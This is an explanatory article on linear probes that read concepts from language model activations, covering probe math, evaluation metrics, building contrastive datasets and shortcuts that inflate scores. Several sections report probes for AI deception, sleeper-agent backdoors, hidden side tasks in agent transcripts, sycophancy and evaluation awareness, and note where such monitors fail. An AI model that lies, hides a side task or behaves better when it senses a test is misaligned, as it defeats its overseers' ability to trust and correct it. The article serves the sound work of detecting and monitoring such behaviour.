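# Linear probes for detecting concepts in language model activations: building the dataset, choosing the layer and sizing the probe

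## What a linear probe is and what it reads

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes only the intermediate numbers a language model computes while processing a text and returns a score for whether some concept is present. It is called linear because it combines those numbers in a weighted sum, and it doesn't change the model. The concept can be anything a person can label, such as whether a word is a verb, a speaker is envious, or a request could end in serious harm. Researchers train probes to learn what information a model holds and where. Companies that run language models also use them, often in somewhat larger versions, to watch for misuse as it happens.

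### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models, a common choice in probing research, have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), one token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, so an 80-character sentence becomes about 20 tokens.

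The model then swaps each token for a vector, an ordered list of numbers, from a lookup table. At this point the word "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. A stack of layers changes that. Each layer contains an attention step, which copies information from earlier tokens' vectors to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an output and adds it:

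vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original lookup vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

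The vector for one token at one layer is an activation (sometimes called a "hidden state" or "embedding"). Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a 20-token sentence produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. The vectors have the same width at every layer because each layer adds its output to the same vector. A linear probe needs one weight for each number in the vector, so it has 4,096 weights for Llama-3-8B, 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 16,384 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

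The choice of token matters because, in these models, a token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's can reflect the whole text. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) on the last token of short texts. The probes scored close to chance (50%) on the lookup vector, before any layer had run, as expected when the only input is a single word or full stop without its context. They scored well above chance at every later layer.

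### The probe

Write h for an activation with d entries. A linear probe has a weight vector w, also with d entries, and a constant b. Its score is

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and the sigmoid function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that one can treat as a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose activations had only three entries, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. Then s = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6 and p ≈ 0.65. This is above the usual cut-off of p = 0.5, or s = 0, so the probe classifies the concept as present. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. The score depends only on how far an activation extends along that direction, and b sets how far it must extend for the probe to classify the concept as present.

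Training adjusts w and b until texts with the concept tend to score high and texts without it low. The most common method is logistic regression, which penalises confident wrong answers. There are other methods, and the choice among them matters more than one might expect. The language model's own weights stay frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without influencing what they measure. They also pointed out that fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A poor result therefore isn't due to a bad starting point.

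A linear probe is very small and takes little compute to run. On Llama-3-8B it has 4,097 parameters, including its constant, or about one for every two million in the model. Scoring an activation takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with the roughly eight billion the model already needs to process one token.

### From labelled text to a tested probe

The ambition probe of Abdelwahab and colleagues illustrates the whole process. They defined ambition, had a language model write matched texts with and without it, and used a second prompted model to label them, refining the prompt until the model's labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time. The resulting concept dataset contained 11,854 labelled texts. They ran each text through the frozen Llama-3-8B and saved the activations at every layer. A text has many tokens but the probe takes one vector, so they kept either the last token's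 activation or the average over all tokens, which is called pooling. They then fitted probes separately for each layer and tested them on texts not used for fitting. They also ran the probes along three-paragraph stories. In one story, the layer-13 probe's output rises above 0.5 when an ambitious passage begins and drops back after it ends.

Abdelwahab and colleagues split each dataset into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. For ambition, that comes to about 8,300, 1,190 and 2,370 texts. The training texts are used to set w and b, and the validation texts are used to make decisions about the probe, such as which layer to read or where to put the cut-off. The test texts are used only for the final measurement. If someone tried all 32 layers on the test texts and reported the best score, part of that score would be luck, and it would shrink on fresh data.

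A random split still leaves the training, validation and test sets looking alike, and real use rarely looks like the training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and they deliberately drew the splits from different sources. Their harmless validation prompts had nothing to do with programming, while the harmless test prompts were all about programming. A cut-off that suited only one kind of traffic would therefore do badly on the test set.

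### Measuring a probe

Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe classifies correctly at a given cut-off. It's easy to understand and works well when half the texts contain the concept, but it's badly misleading when the concept is rare. If one conversation in a thousand is dangerous, a probe that never flags any conversation is 99.9% accurate.

AUROC avoids both the cut-off and the rarity problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text (concept present) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. With a few scores one can skip the curve and count pairs. Take three positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That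 makes nine pairs. The positive at 0.9 beats all three negatives, and so does the one at 0.7. The positive at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.6. Eight wins out of nine give an AUROC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies only four of the same six texts correctly, because the positive scores 0.4 and the negative scores 0.6. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 makes it five out of six but leaves the AUROC unchanged. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks texts, so it can be high even when the cut-off is badly placed.

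A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-positive rates most deployments require. A useful measure is therefore often recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of positives the probe catches when the cut-off is strict enough to flag, say, only 1% of negatives. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm. Their best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. The task was hard for language models too, and the best one they tried as a classifier caught 55%. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them, along with 99 harmless ones.

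### Why a weighted sum can work

There is no obvious reason why something as abstract as ambition should be readable by a weighted sum. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where each c is the vector for one concept that the text brings up. If this holds, then w·h = w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ, and a probe for the first concept needs a w that gives a large product with c₁ and a product near zero with the rest. Say ambition contributes (3, 0) and French contributes (1, 2). The direction w = (2, −1) gives 6 for ambition and 0 for French, so the probe responds to ambition in either language. Note that this w doesn't point along the ambition vector. It tilts away so as to cancel French, and a probe whose training texts were all in English would have no reason to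 learn the tilt.

The architecture doesn't guarantee all this, even though every layer adds to the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that each layer applies non-linear functions to what it receives, so a vector added at one layer has no simple, predictable effect on later layers. The case for linear methods therefore has to rest on how well they work in practice.

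Those results are good for many concepts and poor for some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any failure can be blamed on picking the wrong feature. They propose making the claim about one feature at a time, for a specific model, layer and dataset.

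The choice of feature can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Linear probes on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%. The activations contained the information about colour too, but the colour that counts as "mine" switches with every move, and a linear probe's fixed weights can't undo that switch.

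Days of the week are the standard example of a feature that isn't a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models arrange the seven days in a circle and use it for sums such as "two days after Monday". It also reported that models treat the circle as continuous in time, which now looks doubtful. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at an early layer and found that later layers changed little near each day but abruptly between days. Neither clock times nor ordinary web text produced activations that filled those gaps. The researchers conclude that the days behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

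When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the others, so a linear probe for "Wednesday" can work well. A linear probe can also pick out a run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend. But within the plane of the circle, it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

### Where probes came from

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes under that name in 2016, for networks that recognise images. In ResNet-50, a well-known image-recognition network, probes on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images, and the error fell almost without interruption to 31% at the last block of layers. Layers can't add information about the image that the pixels lacked, but Alain and Bengio argued that they make it easier to use, and linear probes measure this kind of accessibility. Similarly, a photograph of a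 lion and a printout of the file's raw bytes contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the photograph.

Researchers had begun similar work on language slightly earlier, without calling it probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces this work to two 2015 papers on predicting grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Later researchers looked for parts of speech and verb tense in translation systems, then in early transformers such as Google's BERT. Around 2023, interest shifted to truth. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" that separated true statements from false ones across a range of topics.

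Researchers then used probes to detect deception. Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models trained for the experiment to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. The probes were trained on generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no, and they predicted the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applies probes trained on about 153,000 labelled examples to long agent transcripts. In SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent pursues a hidden side task, the paper reports an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that reads only the agent's actions. Its best probes are much larger than linear ones.

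### Studying a model and monitoring one

A probe's accuracy is imperfect evidence about the model because, as Belinkov's review explains, it also depends on the probe and the dataset. A probe with many parameters may learn the task on its own, which is one reason researchers have long disagreed about how simple probes should be. Even without these problems, an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may never use that information, so Lee and colleagues treat "the model represents this" and "the model uses this" as separate claims. Testing the second requires changing the activations and observing the output.

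Someone monitoring a deployed model can mostly ignore these worries. If a probe catches attacks, it matters little how much of the computation the probe did itself. Its behavior on unanticipated traffic and the number of innocent users it disturbs matter more. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold using a weighted error, with weights of 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a legitimate security question. False alarms do less harm when they only trigger a second check. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a language model, and they estimate that a probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a comparable language model monitor.

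Running probes in production also brings engineering problems that don't arise in a research notebook. The system processes many users' requests in one batch and reshuffles them at every step, so even matching an activation to its request takes work. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for this job that lets a probe stop a response midway and lets operators set in advance whether the response should go ahead if the probe fails or runs late.

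The numbers a probe reads also shift slightly, because batch size and rounding affect the arithmetic. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one configuration and ran each under the others. Overall accuracy barely changed, because about as many verdicts flipped from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The number of verdicts that changed was two to nine times what the change in accuracy implied. The probes still ranked the texts in much the same order, so the flips were probably concentrated among texts already close to the cut-off.

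## Writing texts in which the concept is present or absent

A linear probe is trained on labelled activations, without a definition of the concept, so it learns whatever separates the positive texts from the negative ones. If the texts that show ambition are all about business, for example, a probe for business does just as well in training as a probe for ambition, so the fitted probe may detect either one. The usual remedy is to write contrastive pairs, in which the two texts match as closely as possible in everything except the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues at the University of Toronto published their method for writing such pairs with all its prompts, so readers can follow it from start to finish.

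### The Toronto method

The researchers first drafted a definition of the concept, then had a language model produce examples with and without it, without showing the model the draft. Each researcher relabelled the examples alone, going by the draft and by intuition. Based on these labels, they added features that people were using but the draft lacked, and cut features that turned out not to matter. Two or three rounds were enough. They ended up defining ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or a result "through their efforts, skill, or courage". Under this definition, a man who badly wants to win the lottery isn't ambitious.

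Next they chose the sentence structures, before introducing any concept. They drew one to three consecutive sentences at random from books in the free online library Project Gutenberg, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to discard fragments, stray chapter numbers and passages that weren't about people. The remaining 30,000 passages can serve as templates for any concept related to human activity.

For each template, one prompted copy of GPT-4o wrote a text with the concept and another wrote a text without it. Both had the definition, and both had instructions to copy the template's order of subjects and verbs but not its meaning. The setting changed every five examples, from workplaces to sports to politics and so on. One template, in which a Miss Anstice wants "the girls to understand this", became a pair about social media:

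- Ambition present: "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.
- Ambition absent: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

The instructions for negatives said that the text must have nothing to do with the concept and must not show its opposite, so a lazy character wouldn't do as a negative for ambition. The instructions for positives asked for the concept to be obvious from the context. The researchers also searched for word stems such as "ambit" and "aspir", and deleted every pair in which either text named the concept or a close synonym. The remaining positives therefore have to imply the concept. In one envy example, the narrator scrolls through someone's flawless selfies, closes the laptop and suppresses a sigh.

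A generator doesn't always follow its prompt, so the team relabelled every text with a third prompt, in which they gave GPT-4o the concept's definition and told it to answer 1 or 0. They refined this prompt against at least 360 hand-labelled examples for each concept. They kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels.

| Concept | Texts in the dataset | Hand-labelled examples used to check the classifier | People who labelled them | Accuracy of the prompted classifier |
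|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 4 | 98% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 1 | 92% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 1 | 92% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 4 | 93% |

### How good the labels are

Keeping only pairs with opposite labels balances the dataset and removes many labelling errors. Suppose the classifier mislabels 8% of texts, at random. If it mislabels one text in a correctly written pair, both texts get the same label and the pair is dropped. The pair is kept with its labels swapped only if both texts are mislabelled, which happens in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of cases. A wrong label is more likely to get through when the generator wrote the pair incorrectly. If both texts express ambition, a single error gives them opposite labels and the pair is kept, which happens 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 15% of the time. Even if a tenth of all pairs were written incorrectly in this way, only about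 1.7% of the labels in the final dataset would be wrong.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that errors occur at random. GPT-4o both wrote and labelled the texts. If it used a slightly wrong definition of envy when writing, it probably used the same one when labelling, and the filter will keep the faulty texts. Only the human labels can reveal these errors.

For ambition and envy, four people independently labelled 397 and 500 examples, and they could flag an example as borderline. Abdelwahab and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

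κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is how often two labellers agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both concepts came out at 0.75. If half the labels were positive, Pₑ would be 0.5 and P would be 0.875, so two labellers would agree on seven texts out of eight. That is respectable for something as soft as envy.

The researchers then dropped the examples on which the labellers were too divided or unsure, and tested the classifier on the rest. The 98% accuracy for ambition therefore applies only to fairly clear cases. If the classifier had got half of the 37 discarded examples right, its accuracy on all 397 would be about 94%. For investigation and democracy, one person labelled all the examples, so nobody knows how much a second person would have disagreed.

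The labellers were graduate students and engineering interns. The team admits that some examples were quite subjective and that it doesn't know how much error this introduced. Scattered errors at the level estimated above would probably do little harm, since they don't push the probe in any particular direction. A quirk the labellers shared would matter more, because the probe would learn it. For example, another group of labellers might call it a goal when Sarah "needs" her followers to see something.

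Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, built test sets for harmful replies and instruction following. Two language model judges both had to agree with the intended label, and people checked 30–40% of the texts by hand. Hollinsworth and colleagues put the label noise in their deception dataset at 0.74%, but they used another language model's labels as the truth, so the figure measures agreement between models.

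### Other kinds of pair

The two texts in a Toronto pair have similar sentence structure but little else in common. In the pair above, the name changes from Jake to Sarah, and the goal changes from a million followers to a single post. Accidental differences like the names should average out over thousands of pairs. But if the ambitious texts consistently mention numbers and deadlines more often than the other texts, that difference will remain.

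*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares three other designs that hold more factors fixed, using probes for deception, sycophancy and high stakes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The deception dataset uses a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The system prompt, the block of instructions before a conversation, describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. In both versions, the user asks for a fact and the reply is the same true statement with its last five words cut off: "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The sentence could therefore still end truthfully or falsely. The probe uses only the activations from the reply, 7 tokens out of 56, because the system prompt contains the label in plain words.

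In this design, the reply's tokens are identical, so their activations can differ only because of what attention has carried forward from the system prompt. The probe therefore can't rely on differences in topic, length or vocabulary. But the design doesn't show what was carried forward. It could be an intention to deceive, the role of a dishonest character, or just a trace of the word "deceptive".

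The wording of the system prompt then matters far more than the choice of facts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the set of facts explained 2.5%. The default pair told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the resulting probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rank the honest replies as more deceptive. A pair written specifically about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. The researchers found that pair by looking at the test results, which inflates its score, but the gap is still large. The system prompt effectively defines the concept in this design, so it deserves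 the care that the Toronto team put into theirs.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used an even smaller edit. Their 16 pairs contrast a prompt telling the model that it is talking to a real user with one telling it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They took the difference of means as the direction and tested how well it separated real chat messages from MASK questions. In each of six models, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, though some layers fell below chance. With so small an edit, we know exactly what differs within a pair, but not whether the direction represents being evaluated or something closer to the phrase itself.

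In the sycophancy pairs, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the assistant believes. Two replies answer this same message, one agreeing and the other saying that Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan. The probe uses activations only from the reply, but the model processes the reply with the user's claim in context. This design holds the topic and the user fixed. Checkervarty used it for harmful replies and pointed out that a probe that detects only the topic would score at chance. Everything else about the replies can still vary, including their length and tone. In this example, the sycophantic reply also repeats the user's words.

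High stakes are a property of a situation, so it's hard to change the stakes while keeping the rest of the text the same. McKenzie and colleagues therefore matched situations loosely. One pair contrasts a low-stakes question about which features a new park should have with a high-stakes request for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail. Vocabulary, tone and length all vary, and the high-stakes message contains the words "Lives are at stake", which a keyword search would find. This is the loosest of the three designs, but a tighter one may not be possible for some concepts.

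How the training pairs differ affects what the probe can detect. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on two outside datasets. In AI Liar, much as in the training pairs, the honest and deceptive versions have identical answers, and only the background in the system prompt makes one of them a lie. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95, although the set has only 54 examples. In Roleplaying, the background is the same and the answers differ, and the best probe scored 0.706. Both datasets are labelled "deception", but the probes had learned only from pairs in which the context made the difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a larger model may partly make up for the mismatch. It still seems wise to write training pairs that differ in the way real cases will.

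### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a text that lacks the concept but closely resembles texts that have it. Most of the Toronto negatives are easy, because the instructions required them to have nothing to do with the concept. A probe trained on them therefore has few examples from which to learn the difference between ambition and, say, diligence or wishful thinking.

The sycophancy dataset deliberately includes hard negatives. In 29% of its negatives, the user is right and the assistant sincerely agrees. These replies read just like sycophancy, so a probe must take into account whether the user's claim is true to classify them correctly.

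Including sincere agreements among the negatives gives only limited protection. A probe that detected only agreement would give every sycophantic reply a higher score than the 71% of negatives that correct the user and the same score as the 29% that agree. Counting a tie as half a win, its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.145 ≈ 0.86. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe scored 0.879 on their held-out arithmetic questions. If that set has a similar share of sincere agreements, their probe barely beats one that detects only agreement. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the probes separate sycophantic from sincere agreement, and that the scores may therefore partly reflect replies repeating the user's words.

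The fix is to report the score on hard negatives separately. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) does this for ten concepts. For references to JSON, a common data format, the hard negatives were pieces of code that handle data structures without mentioning JSON. The paper compares two main detectors. One is a difference of means, computed from 25 minimal-pair sentences written by an AI agent. The other is an "activation oracle", a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Against all negatives they were nearly level, with AUROCs of 0.892 for the difference of means and 0.877 for the oracle. Against hard negatives alone, the scores were 0.856 and 0.756. This gap was not visible in the combined scores because each concept had 36 random negatives and only two to eight hard ones. With so few hard negatives, the separate scores are rough too, so it would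 be better to write more of them when building a test set.

### Filtering by what the model knows

A text can be labelled for ambition without considering which model will read it, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. If the model believes that Bishkek is in Germany, then agreeing with a professor who says so is a mistake, and labelling it as deception trains the probe to detect the wrong thing.

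Researchers check what the model believes before they use an example. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, did this even for spam. They asked the model whether each email was spam and compared its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, for "Yes" and "No". They kept a spam email only if "Yes" had the higher logit, and a legitimate email only if "No" did. This filter is lenient because it admits emails on which the model was almost undecided, and they suggest requiring a wider margin. For honesty, they used MASK, which presents each question neutrally before applying pressure. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version.

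Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. They paired each question with one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that encourage lying, and they discarded questions that the model got wrong under a neutral prompt. They note that the method has a gap, because a model asked to play a character may adopt the character's beliefs during the conversation, even if it answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

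Lies are harder to label correctly when researchers have trained the model to tell them. A model fine-tuned to state that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might have only memorized the sentence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs their labels assume, which makes many earlier lie-detection results, good and bad, hard to interpret. They then trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies.

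Their check is circular, as they point out. Proving that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so the test can only include lies that some method can expose. Here the method was reading the model's reasoning, so the test leaves out models that lie without writing down their reasons.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement: the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as tool output; the model asserts the statement once the researchers remove the pressure to lie; or the model went through training in which it could succeed only by absorbing the statement. They built their training data around the first kind because the label then depends on the conversation, so the same texts work for any competent model. With belief filters based on a model's own answers, researchers must rerun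 the filter for each new model.

### Text from the model and text from elsewhere

GPT-4o generated all the Toronto texts, and models such as Llama-3-8B only processed them, so the data are off-policy for every model that the team probed. This approach takes few resources, and the same dataset can be used for any number of models. But people usually want to monitor text that a model generates itself.

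A transformer computes its activations from the tokens in its context, regardless of who wrote them. If the probed model had produced the sentence about Jake in the same context, the activations would be the same, apart from rounding. On-policy and off-policy data therefore differ only in which texts occur and what precedes them. The risks are that off-policy text contains sentences the model would almost never write, or that it lacks the circumstances that lead the model to lie without being told to.

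The source of the training text seems to matter little for properties that a reader can judge from the text and its context. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe on Mistral-Small-24B detected invented names and facts about equally well whether its training text came from that model or from Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate "observer" model read other models' answers to detect claims that the source documents don't support. One probe worked for six generators, and leaving a generator out of training lowered the score by about 0.02.

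In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), however, several truth and lie probes often failed on falsehoods that models had generated while playing characters with false beliefs. This result is hard to interpret because it's unclear whether a falsehood told in character is a lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on off-policy facts and tested them on ten sets of on-policy replies. Their default probe averaged 0.689, while probes trained on part of each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe could therefore have separated the replies in those nine sets, but training on the off-policy pairs didn't find the right direction. The gap of about 0.3 isn't due only to off-policy data, because the training and test sets also differed in topic, format and type of lie.

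According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026) that the effect of how the data were generated "varies greatly by behaviour" and matters most when the intent behind a response, rather than its surface form, defines the behaviour. This fits the pattern above. On this evidence, off-policy text is a reasonable choice for ambition or unsupported claims, but a deception probe needs at least an on-policy test set.

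Off-policy training can still work for deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues got strong results on agent transcripts, and nearly all of their training text was off-policy for the models they probed. Mixing on-policy and off-policy text is risky, because if most of the lies come from the model itself and most of the honest replies come from elsewhere, a probe can score well by detecting how natural the text is for the model. They guarded against this by adding off-policy examples to the families of data that contained on-policy ones.

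### The limits of the Toronto data

Abdelwahab and colleagues list several weaknesses besides their student labellers. One is that a single model, GPT-4o, wrote all the texts from a single set of prompts. Its general style can't reveal the label, because it wrote both halves of every pair. But the prompt for positives included extra instructions, for instance that ambition should appear in a positive light, and such differences can show up in the texts. To check that the texts followed their templates, the team only read samples.

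A single generator also limits variety. Checkervarty had four different models write training data and found that the choice of model had almost no effect on the level of performance the probes were approaching. That suggests GPT-4o was as good a choice as another, but it doesn't show that synthetic text can replace real text. Tyagi and Heimersheim used a smaller OpenAI model to generate more spam emails from a handful of real ones. Doubling the number of positives helped, but increasing it ten or twenty times made the probes worse, probably because they began to fit the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were also near duplicates. The Toronto method has some protection here because every pair starts from a new template and the setting keeps changing.

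The most serious limit is that the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. The team writes that its test accuracy "may be slightly misleading" as a result, but results from a similar dataset suggest the effect could be larger. Bajwa and Poesio trained their high-stakes probes on pairs written by GPT-4o. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996 on held-out texts from the same dataset, but each lost between 0.20 and 0.28 on real conversations. The Toronto team also ran its probes on stories, but GPT-4o wrote those too, so it's still unclear whether these probes would lose as much on human writing. Testing them on a few hundred hand-labelled passages by human authors would take little work, and the team already has 30,000 candidates in its Project Gutenberg templates.

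## Shortcuts that let a probe score well without the concept

A shortcut is a feature other than the concept that predicts the label in the dataset. Testing a probe on held-out texts from the same dataset can't show whether it relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut predicts their labels just as well.

A shortcut can contribute more to a probe's score than the concept does. In a toy example, activations have two entries. The concept raises the first by 1, and writing the text as a numbered list raises the second by 3. If every positive text has the concept and is a list, and every negative text has neither property, the positives are all at (1, 3) and the negatives at (0, 0). The difference of means is w = (1, 3), which gives the positives a score of 1 + 9 = 10 and the negatives 0. With a cut-off of 5, the probe correctly classifies every held-out text that follows the same pattern, but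 nine of the ten points come from the list. The probe therefore misclassifies a text with the concept but no list, which scores 1, and a list without the concept, which scores 9.

### What shortcuts look like

Many shortcuts are visible in the text itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out texts, but naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short runs of words, exceeded 95% on most of the same data. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these rewrites as harmless, compared with 83–100% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing.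 Much of what the probes had learned was therefore how harmful requests were phrased. The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

Text length alone can be enough for a probe to score well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors. A single detail in the text can also be enough. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question fell before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, but features of the text alone reached 94–95%, because the year in the question nearly determines the label.

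Some shortcuts depend on how a text relates to its context. An honest answer usually also follows the instructions and is the answer the model is most likely to give. A lie detector may therefore learn to detect disobedience, or text to which the model assigns low probability, and counting the words in the answers wouldn't reveal this.

### Format mistaken for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that notices a test might behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages and taken their high accuracy as evidence of this ability. But many benchmark questions are multiple choice and most follow a rigid template, so a probe could separate them from chat messages by format alone.

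In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated context (evaluation or deployment) from format (benchmark or casual) by building prompts for all four combinations. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as four-option questions or word problems. Casual evaluation prompts were the hardest to find, so Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

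A probe could have used length as a shortcut, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages had a median of 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and matched each bin with the same number of ShareGPT messages of similar length, which left 1,076 prompts in each set.

The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT messages, as in earlier work. The paired probe was trained on all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

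| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was about 99% accurate on the two sets it learned from, but only 51% accurate over all four sets, weighted equally, compared with 98% for the paired probe. The choice of layer made almost no difference. The standard probe still classified almost all the casual messages as deployment after they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without a template, so it was detecting the template rather than the register. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included an answer. Before Devbunova removed these, the standard probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice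 rewrites, so the included answers had partly hidden its reliance on the template.

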